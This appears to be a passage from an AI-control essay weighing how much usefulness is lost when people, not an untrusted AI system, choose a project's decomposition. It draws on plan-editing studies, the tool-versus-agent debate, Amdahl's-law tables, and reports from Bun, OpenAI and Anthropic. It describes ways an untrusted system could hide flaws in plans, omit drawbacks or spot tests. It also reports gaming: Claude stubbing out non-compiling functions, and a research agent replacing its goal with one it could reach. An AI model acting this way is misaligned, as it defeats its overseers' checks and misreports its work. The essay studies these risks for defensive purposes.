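Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one, but on average their edits made the plans slightly worse. Editing clearly improved only the currency plan, which had put two transactions into one step, so that the model carried out just one of them. Although the tutorial had told participants to give each action its own step, most didn't fix this plan well enough to get a correct result.

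In the groups that couldn't edit plans, 79% to 97% of participants also said they trusted the flawed plans to give a correct result. Editing did not make people better judges of the plans, and it increased their mental load and frustration. The group that could both edit plans and correct actions had the highest share of correct results, at 56%, but the differences between the group averages could be due to chance.

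The study probably makes approval look worse than it would be in the town's case. Online workers paid a five-pence bonus for each good plan know less and have less at stake than engineers who will live with the waterworks. Some of the workers' edits may have broken an unfamiliar format without harming the idea of the plan. But none of the flaws in the study was deliberate, and a system could make deliberate flaws harder for reviewers to see.

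*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) studies people who know their subject. It describes a document editor in which an AI agent proposes a plan for a research task, and the researcher can edit the steps, add new ones and assign each step to herself or to the agent. She can also change the plan after seeing early results. Sixteen researchers used the editor on some open questions from their own projects and an ordinary chat assistant on others. Their Cocoa plans had 86 completed steps in total. The researchers edited about a third of these and reassigned 15 between themselves and the agent. They also added 12 steps and deleted 4.

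Most steps therefore went ahead as the agent had written them. The added steps matter most here because reviewers repair omissions by adding steps. After reading the agent's summaries of papers, one researcher added a final step asking what to pursue next. Seeing some results first may help people notice what a plan lacks, but it also lets an untrusted system adapt its next proposals to those results.

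The researchers found Cocoa easier to steer than the chat assistant, with median ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5, but rated the results equally useful. The tasks were unfinished research questions with no answer key, so nobody can tell whether the edits improved the plans. The chat assistant also didn't show an editable plan, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of approving one.

Seven of the sixteen then used Cocoa in their own work for a week. In the lab, most had given every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because they had little time. During the week they kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions, close reading and the central idea of a project. One participant often kept the last step because it concerned the main innovation and they did not trust the agent with that. This is some evidence that experts take back important parts of a plan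 when they have time, but it comes from only seven volunteers.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system that also shows users a plan they can edit. It gives several reasons why planning together might help, including that users contribute what they know about the task and can then monitor the agent less closely. Less monitoring saves effort when the agent is helpful, but with an untrusted agent it is safe only if people can recognise a bad plan, and He and colleagues found that they often can't.

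### Tests written before the plan arrives

When approving a plan, the engineers can rely less on their impression of it if they write acceptance tests before they see it. The contracts that Tomašev and colleagues propose also fix the checks before work starts, but the two sides may negotiate the terms. That would give an untrusted system a say in the terms, so the engineers should write their tests without its input.

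One test is whether the plan covers a list of questions that the council can prepare in advance. A program can enforce this if the system has to label each subtask with the question it addresses, but someone must still read the subtasks to check that the labels are accurate.

A second test is to ask the plan's questions about waterworks that went wrong elsewhere and check whether the answers would have revealed the problem. Suppose another town's new plant corroded its pipes. If the plan's nine questions about cost, capacity and energy use would have revealed nothing wrong there, the plan fails the test. The engineers can do this from published records without involving the AI system, so the system can't recognise the test and behave differently. They can also compare rival plans by how many past failures each would have caught.

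The system may know the famous failures and include a question for each while leaving a gap elsewhere. The engineers can make this harder by using obscure cases and not announcing which ones. Like the list, old cases can't expose a new kind of fault, and people may read a plan less carefully once it has passed every test.

Neither He and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues tried tests of this kind. In the currency task, editing helped only with the kind of flaw that the tutorial had described, which is slight, indirect evidence that people may review plans better when they have something specific to look for. If the engineers read the system's nine sensible questions first, they may find it harder to think of asking about lead.

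## How much usefulness is lost when people keep the choice?

The engineers need time to write questions, review plans and prepare tests, so an AI system that answers a subtask in minutes sits idle for much of the project. The engineers' plans may also be worse than the ones the AI system would have made. If these losses are large enough, the town may drop its safeguards, and a company with faster rivals may never adopt any.

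### Tools that advise and agents that act

People argued about this loss of usefulness long before such systems existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another.

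*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions of the two. Both kinds of system first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely effects and the alternatives. If someone asked a tool how to prevent human suffering, it might list two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases, and the person could choose the second. Karnofsky thought that programmers can separate the calculation from the action in almost all software, so they could build even very advanced AI as a tool. He argued that such a tool would be extremely useful, and that people would have no reason to expect trickery, because neither the calculation nor the summary is aimed at getting them to accept the advice.

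Karnofsky's tool works out the plan itself, so people keep the final decision but not the decomposition. That decision may be enough if the tool's summary is honest. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* repeats Stuart Armstrong's objection that a summary may leave out a drawback that matters to people, or present a suggestion as attractively as possible. The town would then approve a plan without being told about the pipes.

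Gwern's main claim is that tools will lose to agents, partly because the people using the tools slow them down and eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested, and this still helped them win. From about 2007, human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now do little more than prepare the openings. Chess suits this argument well because winning is the whole goal and the rules define it exactly, but a waterworks has no single, exactly defined goal.

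The other part of the argument is that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose what to do next. A medical trial that stops as soon as the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients in a fixed trial. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent that only answers questions is a tool. But this holds only if the agent uses its extra options for its users' benefit. When the town permitted both plan X and plan Y, a wider choice of plans only led the system to propose its own favourite more often.

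Many of Gwern's examples also have little to do with decomposition. They include systems that choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute and which data to learn from. A solver can make all of these choices within a subtask, and the certificate still covers its answer. If people choose the decomposition, the system loses only the choices between subtasks, such as which experiment to run next.

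### How people limit the speed

Suppose people keep a share *f* of a project's work, measured by the time it used to take, and an AI system does the rest *s* times as fast. The project now takes *f* + (1 − *f*)/*s* of the original time, so the overall speed-up is

1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when one part speeds up. Gwern applies it to people who supervise AI systems. If a trading firm's staff account for half the delay in each decision, better software can't make those decisions more than twice as fast.

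| Share people keep | Rest is 10 times as fast | Rest is 50 times as fast | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 34 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If a system works 50 times as fast as people, keeping 10% of the work for people reduces the overall speed-up from 50 to 8.5, and keeping 30% reduces it to 3.2. If people keep 30%, even a solver that answers instantly would raise the speed-up only to 3.3. As solvers get faster, nearly all the remaining gains come from giving people less to do, so people face more pressure to hand over their share.

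Whether the delay matters depends on the project. If the town's study used to take 100 working days and the engineers keep 10 of them, it now takes 11.8 days, compared with two if no people were involved. Ten extra days matter little for a waterworks that will run for decades, but a trading firm that takes six times as long as its rivals will soon go out of business.

The formula treats the people's share as fixed, though it may well change. A faster solver gives the engineers more answers to read, and each answer may raise another question. But the engineers can also plan the next study while the system works on this one, and give part of their work to software they trust.

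It also measures only time, and a town is better off getting the right plant in twelve days than the wrong one in two. But the AI system might find good plans that no engineer would think of, just as chess programs find strange moves that win. Engineers who approve only what they understand will lose these plans, as also happens with MONA.

### Changing the plan as results arrive

People who fix every question in advance can't use the answers to choose later questions. For example, suppose the town needs the narrowest pipe that keeps enough pressure and can choose from 1,024 diameters. The widest is wide enough, and each certified subtask tests one of the others. If the engineers fix the list of tests in advance, they may have to test all 1,023. If they choose each test after seeing the last result, they can start in the middle and halve the remaining range every time, which takes ten tests.

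If an engineer needs a day to approve each test, those ten tests take ten days. But she can also write a program that always tests the middle of the remaining range, so the project adapts without waiting for her or letting the AI system choose. Much of the advantage Gwern describes is therefore available to people who choose the decomposition themselves, as long as they can say in advance how each result should change the next question. They can't write such a rule for surprises. If a pressure test reveals that half the old pipes leak, somebody has to decide whether the town should still be studying diameters.

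In 2024, Xia, Deng and colleagues built Agentless, which repairs faults in code by following a fixed procedure instead of letting the model decide what to do next. It narrows the search from files to functions to lines, generates several repairs, and uses tests to pick one. It solved 32% of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults from open-source projects, at an average cost of 70 cents per problem. This was more than any open-source agent of the time, although some commercial agents did better. SWE-agent, one of the best-known open-source agents, had solved 18%, but with an older model.

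Agentless shows that the models of 2024 gained little from being free to choose the next step, because they often lost track of what they were doing in long tasks. It is weak evidence about current models. Gowda's results suggest that fixed procedures now help weak models much more than strong ones. People still use fixed procedures, though, and one of the largest programming projects of 2026 ran agents inside loops that a person supervised.

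### One engineer and half a million lines of code

Bun is a program for running JavaScript, with over 22 million downloads a month. Memory errors kept crashing it, and its creator, Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that he translated its 535,496 lines with Claude in 11 days, and estimates that the work would have taken a small team a year.

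Sumner himself made the two main decisions, which were to translate everything at once and to keep the new code as close to the old code as possible. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide for the agents. Before starting on all 1,448 files, he tried the procedure on three. In a typical loop, one copy of Claude wrote code, two looked for errors and a fourth applied the corrections. He ran about 50 such workflows, with up to 64 copies working at once.

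The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and that none of the code worked at first. Fixing compiler errors and failing tests took most of the remaining time. Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the output, and when something went wrong he had Claude change the loop instead of correcting the code by hand. Once, when he asked for every part to compile, Claude replaced functions that didn't compile with empty ones, which met the request just as an empty list passes an incomplete sorting check. He told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject suspicious workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

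Taking eleven days instead of a year is a speed-up of about 33 times. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if people keep no more than 3% of the work. But the year is Sumner's own estimate, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. The evidence that the new version works is stronger. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the released Claude Code program, which runs on Bun, and concluded that the new version was in use on millions of devices.

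The project was unusually easy to direct. The old program defined the goal, and its files supplied a ready-made division of the work. Bun's tests, which contain about a million individual checks, worked on the new version too because they were written in a third language. They served as a composition check, though a weaker one than a proof. Sumner also let Claude choose part of the decomposition. Claude wrote the workflows and worked out where code should go when parts of the program depended on each other in circles. A person choosing every subtask himself could hardly have handled the roughly 16,000 compiler errors that followed.

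### Who directs the work at AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research they hand over to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on, which findings to follow up, and when to scale up, halt or release a system.

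In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It doesn't measure speed-up either, because an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than such figures suggest, since the tasks hardest to automate will take more of its researchers' time.

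High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produce. This doesn't prove that people do the planning, because a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out. The intervention figures are more informative, with over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needing at least one intervention. A researcher might have stepped in to correct the goal, choose the next step or point out a misread result, but OpenAI counts these together.

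Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Level | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a human supervises |
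| AL5 | Finds the problem, decides what work it needs, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without people |

Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March, so almost all of the increase came within five months.

At AL4, a person still writes the high-level prompt and so keeps most of the goal statement, while Claude takes over much of the decomposition. "Supervises" could mean checking every step or glancing at the result. Anthropic's own models assigned the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, so they may share the weaknesses of the system they rated. Outsiders may soon be able to check the ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company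 plans to give embedded evaluators access comparable to its staff's.

Such internal evidence warrants caution. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a survey of model use provided little evidence of the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. If METR is right, people can keep some of the choices and still work much faster.

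Anthropic expects this too. In one of its scenarios, summarised by The Decoder, people keep control of the overall direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. By Amdahl's law, people could then keep at most 1% of the work in the first case and 0.1% in the second. They keep more than that now. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Review is part of integration, so Anthropic might now gain more from faster checking than from handing over more of the planning.

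Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 customer sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average, and about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions. People who hand over the planning may therefore need to step in less often, but they may also hand it over mainly when the task is easy.

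Sessions were more likely to succeed when the user knew the subject. Some hard evidence, such as passing tests, confirmed success in 15% of sessions with users Claude rated as novices, compared with 28% to 33% for users it rated intermediate or higher. The comparison controls for the type and estimated value of the work. It suggests that the system is more useful when people direct it well, and that the town would lose less by leaving the choice to its engineers than to the council.

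### When the AI system plans better, and when it doesn't

A direct comparison of plans favours the AI system, at least when people have already fixed the goal and the scoring. Anthropic had Claude devise methods for correcting unwanted behaviour in AI models. Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while six experienced safety researchers working under the same rules closed 20%. If people had insisted on choosing the methods, they would have given up most of the improvement.

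These scores come from the same benchmarks that the methods trained against, so part of the advantage may not carry over to other tests. A summary for businesses by Winsome Marketing describes another Anthropic experiment with this problem. People chose the question and wrote the scoring rules, and Claude designed every experiment. Claude recovered 97% of the performance it was trying to recover, but its methods didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A planner that is very good at raising a score will also find methods that raise it without improving anything else.

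The results are very different when no score exists. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. It chose its own hypotheses and experiments and wrote a paper, which a researcher from the original study then graded.

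The agents did all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own, so the problems arose later, when the agents had to decide what to do with the results.

The agent with the personas question planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. It tried one, saw some encouraging results and settled on it after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small or artificial datasets. It had 110 hours left but never looked for a seventh. It wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which replaced the goal with one it could reach. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections the human graders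 later made, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw similar failures, except that this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. They found no sign that any agent hid or misrepresented experiments to make its paper look better, so these were failures of judgement. The evidence is still thin. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred approaches to the same questions. Some of the main researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which they disclose as a possible bias.

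These projects might have gone better if people had chosen part of the decomposition. The agents needed the most help with a few decisions, such as whether a small experiment was enough to reject an idea and whether to start again. An experienced researcher could perhaps have made these decisions in a few hours spread over the six days, though nobody tried this.

### What each choice costs

The usefulness people lose by keeping one choice depends on who makes the others. Suppose the town's study used to take 100 days, with 2 spent on the goal statement, 8 on the decomposition, 70 on answering the subtasks and 20 on integration. Suppose also that whatever the engineers hand over becomes 50 times as fast. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever integration takes much longer than planning.

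| What the engineers keep | Their share of the work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Goal statement, decomposition and integration | 30% | 3.2 |
| Goal statement and integration | 22% | 4.2 |
| Goal statement and decomposition | 10% | 8.5 |
| Goal statement only | 2% | 25 |

Handing over the decomposition raises the speed-up from 3.2 to 4.2 if the engineers still combine the results by hand, and from 8.5 to 25 if a program combines them. A good composition check therefore makes it more tempting to use an untrusted decomposer, but it also prevents the decomposer from passing off a failure as a success. If the town has no such check and must weigh the results itself, it gains much less speed from handing over the decomposition and takes a greater risk.

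Keeping control of the goal statement seems to take people little time. Sumner's two decisions came before 11 days of work by dozens of agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic report rapid growth in what their agents do while people still set the direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from carrying out a task, to designing an approach, to deciding which problems are worth working on. A company that never lets an AI system make that last decision may miss a much better problem without noticing. People supplied the problem in all of these cases, so the cases don't measure that loss.

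Whether people lose usefulness by choosing the decomposition themselves seems to vary between experiments. In Anthropic's scored experiment, they would have lost most of the gain, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents might have done better if people had chosen more of the decomposition. A reliable score probably explains much of the difference, because an agent that can measure its progress can use that measurement to decide when to drop a plan. But the models, time limits and subjects also differed.

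The time lost is easiest to see in integration, as the queue for code review at Anthropic shows. Certificates also help most there. Tests did much of the checking, so Sumner did not read a million lines of new code. But passing tests don't show whether a waterworks is the right one, so the engineers would still have to weigh cost against capacity themselves.

None of this evidence isolates how much usefulness is lost when people keep a single choice. Anthropic's "planning decisions" include what to do, how to approach it and what counts as finished, so they mix stating the goal with choosing the decomposition. Its AL4 combines a human prompt with human supervision. The models also improved while both companies were collecting their figures, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from handing over more decisions. The unpublished papers that Kirgis and colleagues used don't provide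 a fair comparison with human planning either, because the people who wrote them had months and far more computing power.

These people also largely trusted their systems. Sumner let Claude draft the guide that every other copy followed. A town that suspects its system of steering would have to check such a guide line by line, and might write it without the system's help. Its engineers would then do a larger share of the work than Sumner did, and the speed-up would be smaller.

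Researchers could separately measure how much usefulness is lost with each choice people keep by giving one model the same unpublished questions under several arrangements. In one, a person would choose only the experiments. In another, she would decide only when to abandon an approach, and in a third she would only interpret the results. The researchers would record her hours, and graders would score each paper without knowing which arrangement produced it. Repeating the comparison with certified answers would show how much time certification saves her.
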